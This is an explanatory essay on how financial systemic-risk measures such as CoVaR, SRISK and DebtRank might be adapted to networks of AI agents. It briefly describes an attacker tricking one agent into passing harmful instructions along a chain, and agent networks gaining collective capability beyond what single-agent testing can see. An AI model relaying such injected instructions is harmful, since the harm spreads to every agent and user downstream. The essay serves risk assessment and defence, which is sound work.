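# Financial systemic-risk measurement as a template for assessing networks of AI agents

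## What systemic risk is, and why it is compared with networks of AI agents

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system fails, rather than just one member. The term comes from finance, where, as *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) notes, it refers to the possible collapse of a whole market or financial system. After the 2008 crisis, economists and supervisors developed ways to estimate this risk and each institution's contribution to it. Some researchers now apply the same ideas to AI agents, which pass work to one another and often run on the same underlying model. These researchers are borrowing methods of measurement from finance, which is separate from asking whether AI endangers banks.

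### Why supervising banks one by one failed

At the start of 2008, five independent investment banks dominated securities dealing in the United States. By the end of September, Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch had gone bankrupt or sold themselves to commercial banks, and the other two had become bank holding companies under the Federal Reserve. Bear Stearns went first, in March. It fell because its lenders stopped lending, even though it held more capital (the owners' funds that absorb an institution's losses before its creditors lose anything) than the rules required. Christopher Cox, who chaired the US securities regulator, wrote in a letter that this was true right up to the weekend of the firm's sale. *Financial Regulation in a System Context* (Morris and Shin, 2008) starts from that letter.

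Morris and Shin argue that lenders' own caution can add to a bank's problems. They accept that runs usually hit weak banks, and a defender of the old rules could reply that a forced sale of assets might have shown Bear Stearns to be insolvent anyway. But suppose Bank 2 has lent money to Bank 1 and then loses money on unrelated loans. The prudent response is to lend less, including to Bank 1, and a supervisor looking only at Bank 2 would approve. Bank 1 then loses funding, as it would in a run, even though nothing in its business has changed. If it cannot replace the money, it has to sell assets, perhaps at fire-sale prices.

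Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011), in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, give a numerical example of a related problem. A bank has $100 of assets, with a 0.5% chance in any quarter of losing more than 6% of their value. A supervisor who will tolerate a 0.5% chance of failure therefore requires $6 of capital. If the bank then loses $2, it has $4 of capital left. It can return to 6% by raising $2 from investors or by cutting its assets to $66.67. Both restore the ratio, so a supervisor concerned only with that bank has no reason to prefer either. If no other bank is in trouble, shrinking does little harm, because healthier competitors take over the lending. If many banks shrink at once, credit becomes scarce and expensive for ordinary firms, and where the banks are all selling the same securities, the price drops and every holder loses more. Troubled banks also tend to prefer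 shrinking, because much of the value that new capital creates goes to existing creditors.

Economists call the supervision of single institutions microprudential. Macroprudential supervision aims to limit distress across the whole financial system because of what such distress costs the economy. Borio (2003), in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation?*, drew this contrast five years before the crisis by treating the banks in an economy as securities in one portfolio. A macroprudential supervisor works from the top down, first deciding how large a loss on the whole portfolio is tolerable and then setting each bank's requirements by how much that bank adds to the loss. A microprudential supervisor works from the bottom up, setting each bank's requirements by that bank's own risk, with no limit set for the total. Only the top-down calculation depends on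 correlations between banks.

Borio also contrasts the microprudential view, in which risk is taken as given from outside, with the macroprudential view, in which institutions partly create it through their reactions, as the shrinking banks do. He concludes that the soundness of every bank is neither necessary for a sound system, since some failures do the economy very little harm, nor sufficient for one. A 2014 BIS speech, *Macroprudential frameworks*, compares microprudential rules to a speed limit that is the same for trucks and cars, regardless of traffic.

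From April 2013, Britain made one body within the Bank of England responsible for the safety of individual firms and another responsible for risks to the system as a whole (Farag, Harland and Nixon, *Bank capital and liquidity*, 2013). How much regulators' practice changed is disputed. *The Macroprudential Myth* (Kress and Zhang, 2024) challenges the conventional account that the 2008 crisis shifted regulators' focus from individual institutions to the system. The distinction between the two aims is useful even if practice changed little.

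### Common exposure and contagion

A common exposure is a dependence that many members share, so that one event hits all of them at once. Before the 2008 crisis, for example, banks, insurers and investment firms in the United States and parts of Europe had made large, similar bets on house prices. When prices fell, these firms lost money at roughly the same time, even those that had no dealings with each other. Hennessey, Holtz-Eakin and Thomas, in their 2011 dissent to the report of the US commission that investigated the crisis, compare this to food poisoning, in which people fall ill together because they ate the same dish, without infecting each other.

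Contagion is the spread of a failure from one member to another through a link between them, which the dissent compares to flu. McCabe (2010), in *The Cross Section of Money Market Fund Risks and Financial Crises*, describes an example. The Reserve Primary Fund was a money market fund, a kind of investment that savers treat almost as cash because a share is supposed always to be worth $1. It held $785 million of Lehman Brothers debt when Lehman declared bankruptcy on September 15, 2008, and the loss on that debt pushed its share price below $1. Investors then pulled money out of other funds too, and prime money market funds, which lend mainly to private borrowers, lost $450 billion, or 21% of their assets, in four weeks. Only about 12% of the funds McCabe studied held any Lehman debt, so a map of who had lent to Lehman would have left out most of the industry.

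Contagion and common exposure need different remedies. Cutting the links between institutions can stop contagion, but it doesn't help firms that all own the same mortgages. Having those firms invest in different assets would reduce their common exposure but leave the debts between them in place. In a real crisis the two problems also worsen each other, as when losses on housing had already used up much of the capital that might have absorbed a trading partner's failure.

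### Capital, value at risk and expected shortfall

Capital is a source of funding for a bank, not money it keeps in reserve, as Farag and colleagues stress. A bank that owns assets worth $100 and owes $94 has $6 of capital. If the assets lose $2, capital falls to $4 and the creditors are unharmed. If they lose more than $6, the bank owes more than it owns and is insolvent. A bank can cover expected losses through the interest it charges. For example, if it lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five to default, it can cover the loss by charging slightly more than 5%. Capital is for losses beyond the expected ones. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) puts the appropriate benchmark for capital in the British system at around 13% of assets, weighted by risk.

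To size that cushion, somebody has to describe the bad end of the range of possible losses. The two usual measures appear in the Basel Committee's *Market risk terminology*, part of the international standards for banks. Value at risk (VaR) is the loss that a bank will exceed only with a stated small probability, such as 5%. Expected shortfall is the average loss within the worst stated share of cases. Take two imaginary banks, each facing 100 equally likely outcomes over the coming year, with each bank's outcomes in order from its worst to its best:

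| Outcome | Bank A's loss ($ million) | Bank B's loss ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst | 14 | 60 |
| 2nd worst | 13 | 20 |
| 3rd worst | 12 | 12 |
| 4th worst | 11 | 10 |
| 5th worst | 10 | 8 |
| 6th worst | 6 | 6 |
| The other 94 | under 6 | under 6 |

The 5% value at risk is $6 million for both banks, because five outcomes in 100 are worse than that. Expected shortfall at the same level is the average of those five losses: (14 + 13 + 12 + 11 + 10) / 5 = $12 million for Bank A, and (60 + 20 + 12 + 10 + 8) / 5 = $22 million for Bank B. Value at risk shows where the worst 5% of losses begin, but not how large they get. If each bank has $15 million of capital, Bank A survives every outcome in the table and Bank B fails in two. The Basel Committee has since moved its market-risk rules to expected shortfall.

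If both banks have lent against the same houses, their worst outcomes coincide. Their five largest combined losses are then 74, 33, 24, 21 and 18, and the expected shortfall of the pair is $34 million. If instead each bank loses nothing when the other is in trouble, the five largest combined losses are 60, 20, 14, 13 and 12, and the expected shortfall is $23.8 million. Every figure in the table is the same in both cases, so a supervisor who had only the table could not tell them apart. Measures such as CoVaR and SRISK are attempts to recover the missing information about whether losses coincide from market prices.

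### From banks to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI model that takes actions through tools over many steps, with limited human review. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) lists moving funds, sending messages, editing records and running code among those actions. Developers can build many separate agents on one foundation model, a large general model that gives them their underlying abilities. An agent network is a set of agents, which may have different owners, that exchange messages, tasks, tools or data. Shared standards, such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, make it easier to connect them.

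Nagaraj and Lee, who both work in the Federal Reserve system, apply the banking concepts directly to AI agents. When many agents run on one foundation model, a fault in that model is a common exposure, and adding more agents that run on the same model does not reduce it. The connections between agents are channels for contagion because an agent that an attacker has tricked can pass a harmful instruction to the next one. They take their vocabulary from banking because its rules for managing faulty models are the most developed, but they say that nothing in the discipline is inherently financial.

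Nagaraj and Lee also conclude that capital, the quantity that much of bank supervision is meant to calculate, has no counterpart for agents. Capital can offset a bank's losses because both are measured in money and because later income can make good a loss. Harm from agents often can be neither measured in money nor made good later. For example, no reserve fund can make leaked medical records private again.

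*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* cautions that systemic risk always depends on its domain, and that the pattern of interactions in a financial collapse probably won't occur anywhere else. This is a good reason not to apply thresholds or network shapes from banking to AI agents. It is a weaker reason not to use the same questions, since we can ask what agents share, how they connect and how bad the worst cases are, just as we do for banks. However, agents have no share prices or audited balance sheets, so a method that depends on either will need a substitute.

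### Danger and aggregate capability

Bank supervisors measure losses. A network of AI agents can also be measured by what the agents can accomplish together. In the Google DeepMind paper *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that artificial general intelligence (AI that can perform any task people routinely perform) may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this the patchwork AGI hypothesis.

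Tomašev and colleagues give the example of a network of agents that produces a financial report which, by assumption, no member could produce alone. Agent A takes the job and asks Agent B to search for market news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends, and Agent A assembles the result. Tomašev and colleagues expect such arrangements to spread because specialised agents are often cheaper than one very capable model, and because dividing the work gets around limits on how much text a single model can handle or which tools it can reach. They think the change could be gradual, or could come suddenly if someone introduced a program much better at assigning tasks to the right agents. The change might not require a central coordinator.

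If they are right, testing agents one by one has the same gap as supervising banks one by one. Most safety methods assume that a developer has access to the whole system before release and can measure what it does, then fix it or hold it back. Nobody has that access to a patchwork of agents. Agents B, C and D may belong to three companies, each of which tests its own product and correctly reports that it cannot write a financial report. Tomašev and colleagues therefore propose monitoring the network itself for signs of collective capability.

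The example is a fairly weak illustration, since a single agent with a search tool, a document reader and the ability to run code could now write the report unaided. The paper also relies on the limits of individual agents, reporting that most models could manage only software tasks of under three hours. Leading agents now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. As single agents become more broadly capable, there is less reason to expect general capability to appear first in a network. But the case against testing agents only one by one still holds if some networks can do things their members cannot.

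Assessing a network therefore involves two quantities. Danger is how bad the harm from the network could be. Aggregate capability is what its members can accomplish together, including what none of them can do alone. Either can be high while the other is low. A thousand copies of one mediocre agent, each with authority to make payments, may be able to do little that a single copy could not, yet one flaw in the shared model could cause a thousand bad payments at once. The four agents writing a financial report can do together what none of them can do alone, but the worst likely result is a bad report.

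Some changes to a network can lower its expected shortfall while raising its aggregate capability. For example, building its agents on several different foundation models reduces their common exposure and may also bring together complementary skills. The expected shortfall would not reflect the added capability unless someone had already worked out what harm that capability made possible.

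## Measures estimated from market prices: CoVaR, marginal expected shortfall and SRISK

Share prices provide some of the missing information about whether banks' losses coincide. They are available for every listed bank, change daily, and reflect losses that investors expect as well as past ones. The best-known measures based on them are CoVaR, which estimates how large the financial system's losses become when one bank is in trouble, and marginal expected shortfall and SRISK, which estimate how badly one bank does when the whole market is in trouble.

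### CoVaR and ΔCoVaR

Adrian and Brunnermeier, in *CoVaR*, published the first version of their measure on September 5, 2008, ten days before Lehman Brothers failed. An institution's CoVaR is the value at risk of the financial system when that institution is in distress, meaning that its own loss has reached its value at risk. ΔCoVaR is how much this exceeds the system's value at risk when the institution is in its median state. At the 5% level:

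Pr(system's loss ≤ CoVaR, given that the bank's loss equals its value at risk) = 95%

ΔCoVaR = CoVaR with the bank at its value at risk − CoVaR with the bank at its median

Distress here is defined by the probability of a loss rather than its size. A 10% fall in a week might be routine for a risky broker but catastrophic for a cautious savings bank. If distress meant a fixed percentage loss, the cautious bank could look more dangerous simply because only an extreme event would make it lose that much.

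To estimate the measure, Adrian and Brunnermeier convert each institution's weekly share returns into losses, so that a 3% fall in the price counts as a loss of 3%. The system's loss is the average across all listed financial institutions, with larger ones counting for more. They then fit a line that relates the system's loss to the bank's:

system's 5% tail loss = α + β × bank's loss

An ordinary regression would run this line through the middle of the data and predict the system's average loss. Quantile regression places it near the top, so that only about 5% of weeks lie above it. It chooses the line with the smallest total penalty, where each point by which the system's actual loss exceeds the line adds 0.95 and each point by which it falls below adds 0.05. The line sits this high because errors above it are penalised nineteen times as heavily as errors below it. The method does not assume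 that losses follow a bell curve.

Suppose α is 4% and β is 0.6, so that the system's 5% tail loss rises by 0.6 points for each point of the bank's loss. The bank loses nothing in its median week, and its value at risk is 10%. The system's value at risk is then 4% in the bank's median week and 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 10% when the bank is in distress. ΔCoVaR is the difference, 6 points. A second bank with a value at risk of 25% and a β of 0.1 has a ΔCoVaR of 2.5 points. It is much riskier for its own shareholders, but its bad weeks are much less strongly associated with the system's.

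Adrian and Brunnermeier studied 1,823 listed US banks, brokers, insurers and property companies from 1971 to mid-2013, and found only a weak relation between an institution's value at risk and its ΔCoVaR. To let the estimates change from week to week, they added seven market conditions from the previous week to the regressions, including stock-market volatility and how much more interest banks pay than the US government to borrow for three months.

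The method needs a long history of returns. Each institution had to have at least 260 weeks of data, and the average one had 736. The worst 5% of 736 weeks is about 37 weeks, and the worst 1% is about seven. The longest record was 2,209 weeks, and even there the worst 1% is only 22 weeks.

ΔCoVaR measures the association between a bank's distress and the system's loss, and does not show that the bank causes the loss. Two banks that share only a common exposure, such as loans against the same houses, will both get a high ΔCoVaR, even though closing either beforehand would have saved the system very little. ΔCoVaR can also understate a dangerous bank's effect, because other institutions may rearrange their business to avoid the bank, and then its spillovers won't show up fully in prices. Adrian and Brunnermeier say that causal claims need a specific model of how losses spread, and that regulators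 should not use ΔCoVaR as an explicit target or to set taxes.

Adrian and Brunnermeier regard ΔCoVaR's sensitivity to common exposure as an advantage. If a regulator split one dangerous bank into ten identical smaller ones, none would look important by size, yet all ten would fail together. ΔCoVaR gives each of them the same score as the original bank. Adrian and Brunnermeier call such institutions "systemic as a herd". The scores therefore can't be summed to give the system's total risk, which matters for anyone who wants to divide that total among its members.

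### Marginal expected shortfall and SRISK

*Measuring Systemic Risk* (Acharya, Pedersen and colleagues, 2010) models damage to the wider economy as beginning when the banking sector as a whole falls short of capital. A bank therefore contributes to a crisis by being short of capital at the same time as the others. When the British bank Barings collapsed in 1995, the rest of the system had enough capital to absorb the failure, and the Dutch bank ING bought Barings and took on its debts with little government involvement.

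Marginal expected shortfall is the simplest part of Acharya and colleagues' calculation. It is a bank's average share-price loss on the 5% of days in a year when the stock market did worst, about a dozen trading days. For Bear Stearns in the year to June 2007 it was 3.15%, the third highest among large US financial firms. Banks already used the same arithmetic to work out how much each trading desk loses on days when the bank as a whole does badly. Acharya and colleagues apply it to the whole banking system, with individual banks in place of trading desks.

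A dozen ordinary bad days are much milder than a crisis, so Acharya and colleagues extrapolate from them by assuming that extreme losses follow a power law, in which each tenfold drop in probability multiplies the size of the loss by the same factor. The multiplier from an ordinary bad day (one in the worst 5%) to a crisis is (5% / p)^(1/ζ), where p is the probability of the crisis and ζ measures how quickly losses become rarer as they grow. If ζ is 3 and the crisis is 100 times rarer than an ordinary bad day, the multiplier is about 4.6, and a bank that loses 3% on bad days would lose about 14%. Acharya and colleagues also include a correction for costs that appear only in a crisis, and acknowledge that a sample without a crisis will probably miss most of them.

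Brownlees and Engle (2017), in *SRISK*, add the bank's debts. SRISK is the capital that an institution would, on average, lack after a severe fall in the market, which they set at more than 10% within a month. They assume that the bank's debts stay the same while its shares lose value:

SRISK = k × debt − (1 − k) × equity × (1 − expected fall in equity)

Here k, set at 8%, is the share of its assets that a bank should hold as capital. Equity is the market value of the bank's shares.

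Take a bank with debt of 900 and equity of 100. Its assets are worth 1,000, so it needs capital of 80 and has 20 to spare. If its shares lose half their value in a crisis, its equity falls to 50 and its assets to 950, so it needs 76 and is 26 short. The formula gives the same answer: 0.08 × 900 − 0.92 × 50 = 26. Heavy borrowing can matter more than a volatile share price, since a bank with the same equity but debt of only 400 would be just 4.4 short even if its shares lost 70%.

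The expected fall in equity is the hard part, since few months on record include a 10% fall in the market. Brownlees and Engle therefore simulate them:

1. They fit a statistical model, of a type called GARCH, in which the volatility of the bank's shares and of the market changes daily in response to recent returns. A companion model does the same for the correlation between the two.
2. They divide each past day's returns by the volatility that the model gives for that day, and adjust for the correlation. This leaves a stock of past shocks on a common scale.
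3. They draw 22 trading days of shocks at random from that stock and run them through the model to produce one imaginary month. They repeat this many times.
4. They keep only the months in which the market falls by more than 10%, and average the bank's losses over them.

The system's total SRISK is the sum of the SRISK of every firm with an expected capital shortfall. Brownlees and Engle leave out firms with surplus capital because in a crisis that capital is unlikely to reach the firms that need it.

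Firms can rank in the opposite order depending on whether a measure conditions on the firm or on the system. Adrian and Brunnermeier give the example of a venture capital firm, whose returns depend mostly on the luck of its own investments. It will probably suffer in a financial crisis, so it does badly on a measure that conditions on the system. But a terrible year at the firm is very little evidence about the state of the financial system, so its ΔCoVaR is low. A supervisor should condition on the system, as SRISK does, to find out which firms will need money in a crisis, and on the firm, as ΔCoVaR does, to find out which firm's distress tends to accompany wider trouble.

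### How well the measures did in 2007 to 2009

SRISK's most impressive result is its ranking for the first quarter of 2005, more than two years before the crisis. Brownlees and Engle computed it using only data available at the time. The top contributors included Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the mortgage companies that the US government took over in September 2008, along with Bear Stearns, Lehman Brothers and Morgan Stanley. The system's total shortfall stayed near $100 billion until July 2007, then quadrupled in about six months and peaked at about $800 billion after Lehman failed.

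The same estimates were also badly wrong about Citigroup and the insurer AIG. Both appeared to have enough capital until July 2007, then became two of the largest contributors to the shortfall. By the end of 2008 AIG had needed a rescue, and Citigroup had federal guarantees on $301 billion of troubled assets. SRISK was good at identifying firms that were already heavily indebted, but much less good at identifying those whose problems investors had not yet noticed.

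Brownlees and Engle also tested whether SRISK predicted which firms would need public support. Of 95 large financial firms, 40 drew on the emergency programmes after March 2008. A firm with 1% more SRISK in March tended to need about 0.6% more support. Adding SRISK to a model that already included size, volatility, industry and the fall in the firm's share price raised the share of variation explained from 18.2% to 21.5%. The improvement was small, and the crisis was already well under way by March 2008.

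Acharya and colleagues report a June 2007 ranking based on marginal expected shortfall, leverage and industry, with Bear Stearns first, followed by Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae, Lehman Brothers and Merrill Lynch. They chose the weights on these three inputs by fitting them to the losses that firms later suffered, so nobody could have produced the ranking in June 2007. Brownlees and Engle make the same objection.

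A better test came in spring 2009, when the Federal Reserve examined the 19 largest US banks and told ten of them to raise a total of $74.6 billion in capital. A bank's marginal expected shortfall over the preceding year had a correlation of about 0.6 with the capital it had to raise, as a share of the capital it already held. For leverage alone, the correlation was about 0.3. Marginal expected shortfall, computed from a dozen days of share prices, therefore captured a fair amount of what examiners found in two months with the banks' books. But the prices came from the middle of the crisis, and the examiners' findings were also estimates of what would happen if the economy got worse.

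ΔCoVaR's record is harder to interpret. It was low during the credit boom of 2003 to 2006 because markets were calm. Adrian and Brunnermeier had expected this, since banks tend to take more risk when volatility is low, so they built a forward version. They regressed each firm's ΔCoVaR, scaled by the firm's size, on its characteristics up to two years earlier, including leverage, size and reliance on short-term borrowing. Forecasts from data up to the end of 2006 explained 36.6% of the variation in ΔCoVaR across 378 bank holding companies during the crisis. Forecasts of ordinary value at risk explained 1%. The forward measure was also relatively high during the boom, when a warning would have been useful. However, the test only compared the forecasts with later values of ΔCoVaR, which is also calculated from share prices. It doesn't show that the forward measure could have predicted which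 banks would fail, or how much harm they would do.

Predicting when a downturn will come is a separate task from ranking firms. Giglio, Kelly and Pruitt (2016), in *Systemic risk and the macroeconomy*, tested 19 measures against several decades of economic data from the United States and Europe. According to Brownlees and Engle, many of the individual measures did not predict bad economic outcomes. When Giglio and colleagues combined the measures into indexes, the indexes did predict later economic shocks in data not used to build them.

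Brownlees and Engle reply that the main US sample, from 1946 to 2011, contains only three financial crises, and that the 19 measures included a one-day marginal expected shortfall but not SRISK. An early version of the paper had confused the two measures. In Brownlees and Engle's own tests, total SRISK rose before industrial production fell and unemployment rose, most clearly at horizons approaching a year. But those tests cover only 2003 to 2012, a period dominated by one crisis, so the objection that there are too few crises applies even more strongly to their own results.

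### Simpler measures and disagreeing models

Critics have asked whether these measures add anything to simpler statistics. They would add very little if returns followed a bell curve. Adrian and Brunnermeier show that ΔCoVaR at the 5% level would then equal 1.645 × the bank's correlation with the system × the system's volatility, so on any given day only the correlation would differ between banks. Marginal expected shortfall would equal the market's expected shortfall times the bank's beta, the standard measure of how strongly a share moves with the market, so it would rank banks in the same order as beta.

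The two formulas can also give different comparisons of the same banks. Suppose two banks each have a correlation of 0.6 with the market, but one has daily volatility of 2% and the other 4%. If the market's daily volatility is 1.5%, their betas are 0.8 and 1.6. The second bank's marginal expected shortfall is twice the first's, about 5% against 2.5%, while their ΔCoVaRs are identical. Acharya and colleagues criticize CoVaR for this. The criticism matters less when the aim is to learn what a bank's distress indicates about the system, since a more volatile share price alone doesn't make that distress more informative.

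Real returns have many more extreme values than a normal distribution would produce, and Acharya and colleagues found that marginal expected shortfall explained losses in the crisis better than beta. Brownlees and Engle compared SRISK's rankings with those from eight other statistics, including assets, volatility and leverage. No rank correlation exceeded 0.40, and the highest were with leverage and the expected fall in equity, both of which are in the SRISK formula. SRISK therefore doesn't duplicate any one of these statistics, but it is still a fixed combination of debt, equity and sensitivity to the market, and it contains no information about who has lent to whom.

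SRISK's dollar amounts are less reliable than its rankings. In the example above, raising the capital requirement from 8% to 10% increases the bank's shortfall from 26 to 45, because 0.10 × 900 − 0.90 × 50 = 45. When Brownlees and Engle made the same change for real firms, the top of the ranking stayed fairly stable. A Federal Reserve note (2020) argues that SRISK is also generally too low because of how it defines a shortfall. A bank that is 10 short of capital in half of the simulated crises and has 10 too much in the other half has an SRISK of zero, because the surpluses cancel the shortfalls. The note proposes a corrected version. Iyengar, Luo and colleagues (2017) object that SRISK relies on share prices with little checking against firms' accounts, and suggest an alternative built from financial statements.

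The choice of statistical model also matters. Adrian and Brunnermeier checked whether losses exceeded each firm's own value at risk about as often as they should. For the worst 1% of weeks, quantile regression passed for 46% of firms and a GARCH model for 20%. For the worst 5%, the figures were 52% and 70%. Both methods therefore failed for many firms at estimating a single firm's losses, which is easier than estimating joint losses. The two methods produced similar ΔCoVaRs where both worked, but the GARCH model gave no usable estimate for 44% of firms.

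Models also tend to disagree most in market turmoil, when their readings matter most. Brownlees and Engle found that rankings from a model with constant volatility diverged most from their own during the crisis. *Model risk of risk models* (2016), by Jon Danielsson of the London School of Economics and his colleagues, found that common risk models give similar readings in calm markets and very different ones in turmoil.

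Danielsson's objection is more basic, and better statistics would not remove it. When many banks act on a risk measure, they can help cause the losses it is supposed to predict. Like Borio, he argues that institutions create part of the risk through their own reactions, which he and Hyun Song Shin call endogenous risk. In a calm market, measured risk is low, so limits that depend on it allow banks to borrow and buy more. Their buying supports prices and keeps the market calm while their debts grow. When prices drop, measured risk jumps at every bank, and the limits force them all to sell at once.

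The forward version of ΔCoVaR partly addresses the problem of calm prices hiding risk, because it rises with leverage even when prices are calm. But its coefficients are estimated on data from decades when no regulator used it. If one did, banks would change their behaviour to score better, and the estimated relation between their characteristics and their risk might no longer hold. Adrian and Brunnermeier note that each institution's ΔCoVaR depends on the risks that others take and shifts as the rules change.

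### Applying the measures to networks of agents

Estimating these measures requires a long series of losses, in one unit, for each member and for the whole system, including some periods of distress. The measures can warn of losses in advance only if a market prices those losses before they happen. Agent networks have no such market. The closest substitute is the share price of a company that develops or runs agents, but that price depends on the company's entire business, and it reflects harm to outsiders only to the extent that investors expect the company to pay for it.

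A busy network can produce a long data series, since it can log more actions in a day than a bank has weeks of share prices, but its agents can change quickly. Five years of a bank's returns are useful because the bank remains recognisably the same over that period. A developer may replace the model underneath an agent several times in a year, and each new model can fail in different ways. Harm from agents also lacks a common unit, whereas a share price combines different kinds of bad news about a bank into one number.

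A log might contain thousands of failures by single agents but none by the network as a whole, which is where data on distress is most needed. Acharya and colleagues could extrapolate from bad days to a crisis because they assumed that the same power law governs both. Nobody has grounds for assuming this about agents, and small failures are a poor guide to a large one if it happens through a different mechanism.

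An operator could still replace share-price losses with logged harm by choosing one kind of harm and recording it consistently. Suppose a company runs 200 payment agents and logs how much money each one wrongly pays out every hour for 10,000 hours. In the 500 hours when Agent A wrongly paid out the most, the network's total exceeded $9,000 in only 5% of hours. In the 500 hours closest to Agent A's median, the total exceeded $2,000 in 5% of hours. The $7,000 difference is a version of ΔCoVaR in dollars.

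ΔCoVaR would not work if mistakes were rare. If Agent A pays out money wrongly in only 1% of hours, its 5% value at risk is zero, the same as its median, so the regression formula gives a ΔCoVaR of zero however disastrous that 1% is. Marginal expected shortfall is more suitable because it would count rare disasters. The operator could average Agent A's share of the harm over the hours in which the network did the most harm. SRISK is the hardest of the three to apply to agents, because it measures a shortage of capital, which agents have no equivalent of.

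Logged harm has a further weakness that share prices partly avoid, because a log contains only harm that has happened and been noticed. If a network becomes able to do something dangerous but hasn't yet done it, the log doesn't change. For that reason, none of these measures can estimate aggregate capability, whether they use prices or logs.

Conditioning on distress doesn't depend on market data. A bank supervisor can't make a bank fail as an experiment, so has to wait for one to get into trouble. The operator of an agent network can build a test copy, cause one agent to fail, and measure the harm to the rest. This corresponds to ΔCoVaR, which conditions the system's outcome on a member's distress. The operator can also disable a shared tool or introduce a fault into the foundation model and see which agents do worst. That test corresponds to marginal expected shortfall and SRISK, which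 estimate how a member fares when the whole system is in distress.

Deliberately causing failures can also show whether one agent's failure makes others fail, which ΔCoVaR cannot show even with forty years of share prices. Suppose that all 200 payment agents run on one model that misreads a certain type of invoice. Whenever such invoices arrive, all 200 agents make mistakes, so every agent looks extremely dangerous in the logs, as with the ten identical banks. If the operator corrupts only Agent A in a test copy of the system and the other agents keep working correctly, the problem is common exposure, and removing Agent A would prevent only its own mistakes. If the others start to fail as well, there is contagion, and isolating Agent A would help. The test covers only the failures that the operator thought to cause, and agents in a copy may not behave as they do with real customers.

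## Network models of how failure spreads between institutions

Share prices can show which banks tend to lose money together, but not how one bank's failure would spread to another. To model that, economists need a map of who owes how much to whom and a rule for what happens when a bank can't pay. Much of the data for the map is confidential, and different rules can produce very different forecasts from the same map.

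### Clearing the debts

The standard rule comes from *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001). Its model starts with each bank's debts and the value of its outside assets, such as mortgages and securities. In the model, a bank never pays out more than it has (limited liability), and its owners keep nothing unless it pays its creditors in full. A bank that can't pay in full pays the same fraction of every debt (proportional repayment).

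Suppose Bank A owes Bank B 100 but has only 60. B owes Bank C 80 and has 10 in assets besides its claim on A. If A paid in full, B would have 110, and its equity would be 30. Instead, A pays 60, which leaves B with 70. B pays all of it to C, which receives 10 less than it is owed. A's shortfall is 40, but B's equity absorbs 30 of it.

We can work out a chain like this from one end to the other. Banks also lend in circles, however, so what one bank can pay may depend on a second bank whose payments depend on the first. Eisenberg and Noe therefore look for a set of payments that satisfies this equation for every bank at once:

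payment by a bank = the smaller of (its total debts) and (its outside assets + the payments it receives)

Mathematicians call the solution a fixed point, because putting those payments into the right-hand side gives the same payments back. Suppose banks X and Y each owe 100, half to the other bank and half to depositors. After a loss, X has outside assets of 20 and Y has 50. If Y pays in full, X receives 50 from it and has 70, so X can't pay its 100. If X pays 70, half of that goes to Y, which then has 85. But if Y pays only 85, X has only 62.50. The corrections get smaller each time, and the payments settle at 60 for X and 80 for Y.

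Eisenberg and Noe proved that a solution always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. A later paper with the same main title, *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2022), showed that those conditions are needed only if no firm in the network has any cash.

Losses in this model pass from one institution to another without growing in total. A's shortfall of 40 became a loss of 30 for B's owners and 10 for C. In the circular example, depositors receive 30 from X and 40 from Y, which together equal the two banks' outside assets. Visentin, Battiston and D'Errico (2016), in *Rethinking Financial Contagion*, call this loss conservation. They point out that many contagion studies therefore rule out amplification before looking at any data.

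### How much defaults add

Glasserman and Young (2013), in *How Likely is Contagion in Financial Networks?*, used the clearing model to calculate how much the links between banks add to expected losses. They compared a network with an imaginary version in which they had removed every loan between banks and given each bank safe assets or debts of the same net value. Both versions then suffer the same random losses on outside assets. The links increase the expected loss by at most:

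δ / (1 − β)

Here δ is the chance that a bank's own losses exceed its capital, averaged across banks and weighted by size. β is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other banks. If β is 43%, at most 43% of a failing bank's shortfall falls on other banks, at most 43% of that passes to other banks in the next round, and so on. Dividing by 1 − β adds up these rounds.

The highest β among the European banks in a 2011 stress test was 0.43. If δ is 1%, the links add at most 0.01 / 0.57 = 1.75% to expected losses. Glasserman and Young also assumed bankruptcy costs that destroy a further 50 cents for each dollar of shortfall, which raises the limit to 0.015 / (1 − 1.5 × 0.43), or 4.2%. Even these small figures overstate the effect of contagion, because they count every missed payment separately. In the chain above, A's shortfall of 40 and B's shortfall of 10 would count as 50.

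The result depends on banks being fairly safe to begin with. If δ were 10%, as it might be in a crisis, the same formula would give 17.5%. The result also assumes that once a loss passes a given size, the expected further loss doesn't increase. That excludes the power laws that Acharya and colleagues used to extrapolate from bad days to a crisis. Because the stress test did not publish what banks owed each other, Glasserman and Young had to assume that each bank borrowed as much from other banks as it lent to them.

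In most simulations of national banking systems, chains of defaults are rare. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) reports that researchers found relatively little scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, and somewhat more in Germany and the Netherlands. A later review, *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017), concludes that the failure of a few banks is unlikely to set off a domino effect in practice. However, many of these models transmit losses only when a bank defaults, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

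Glasserman and Young accept that other channels may matter more. They cite a Basel Committee estimate that only about a third of the losses banks attributed to their trading partners' credit risk during the crisis came from defaults. The rest came from falls in the value of claims on partners that had become less likely to pay.

### DebtRank and distress before default

*DebtRank* (Battiston, Puliga and colleagues, 2012) introduced a measure in which distress spreads before anyone defaults. The impact of a borrower on a lender is the size of the loan divided by the lender's capital, up to a maximum of 1. Suppose B has capital of 40 and has lent 20 to A, so A's impact on B is 0.5. If A loses 40% of its capital, B loses 20% of its own (0.5 × 40%), or 8. If B's impact on C is also 0.5, C loses 10% of its capital. In the clearing model, neither B nor C would lose anything, because A can still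 pay.

To calculate bank A's DebtRank, Battiston and colleagues assume that A defaults and follow the distress through the network until it stops spreading. They then add up the distress of all the other banks, weighting each by its share of the network's economic value. Each bank passes on distress only once, which prevents the same loss from circulating forever.

"DebtRank: Too Central to Fail?" applied the DebtRank measure to the 22 institutions that borrowed most from the Federal Reserve's emergency programmes between 2007 and 2010. Early in the crisis the average DebtRank was 0.08, meaning that one institution's default would affect 8% of the network's value on average. At the peak of the crisis it was 0.52. In another test, every institution started with a 10% loss, and the total loss grew to between 22% and 65%, depending on the period.

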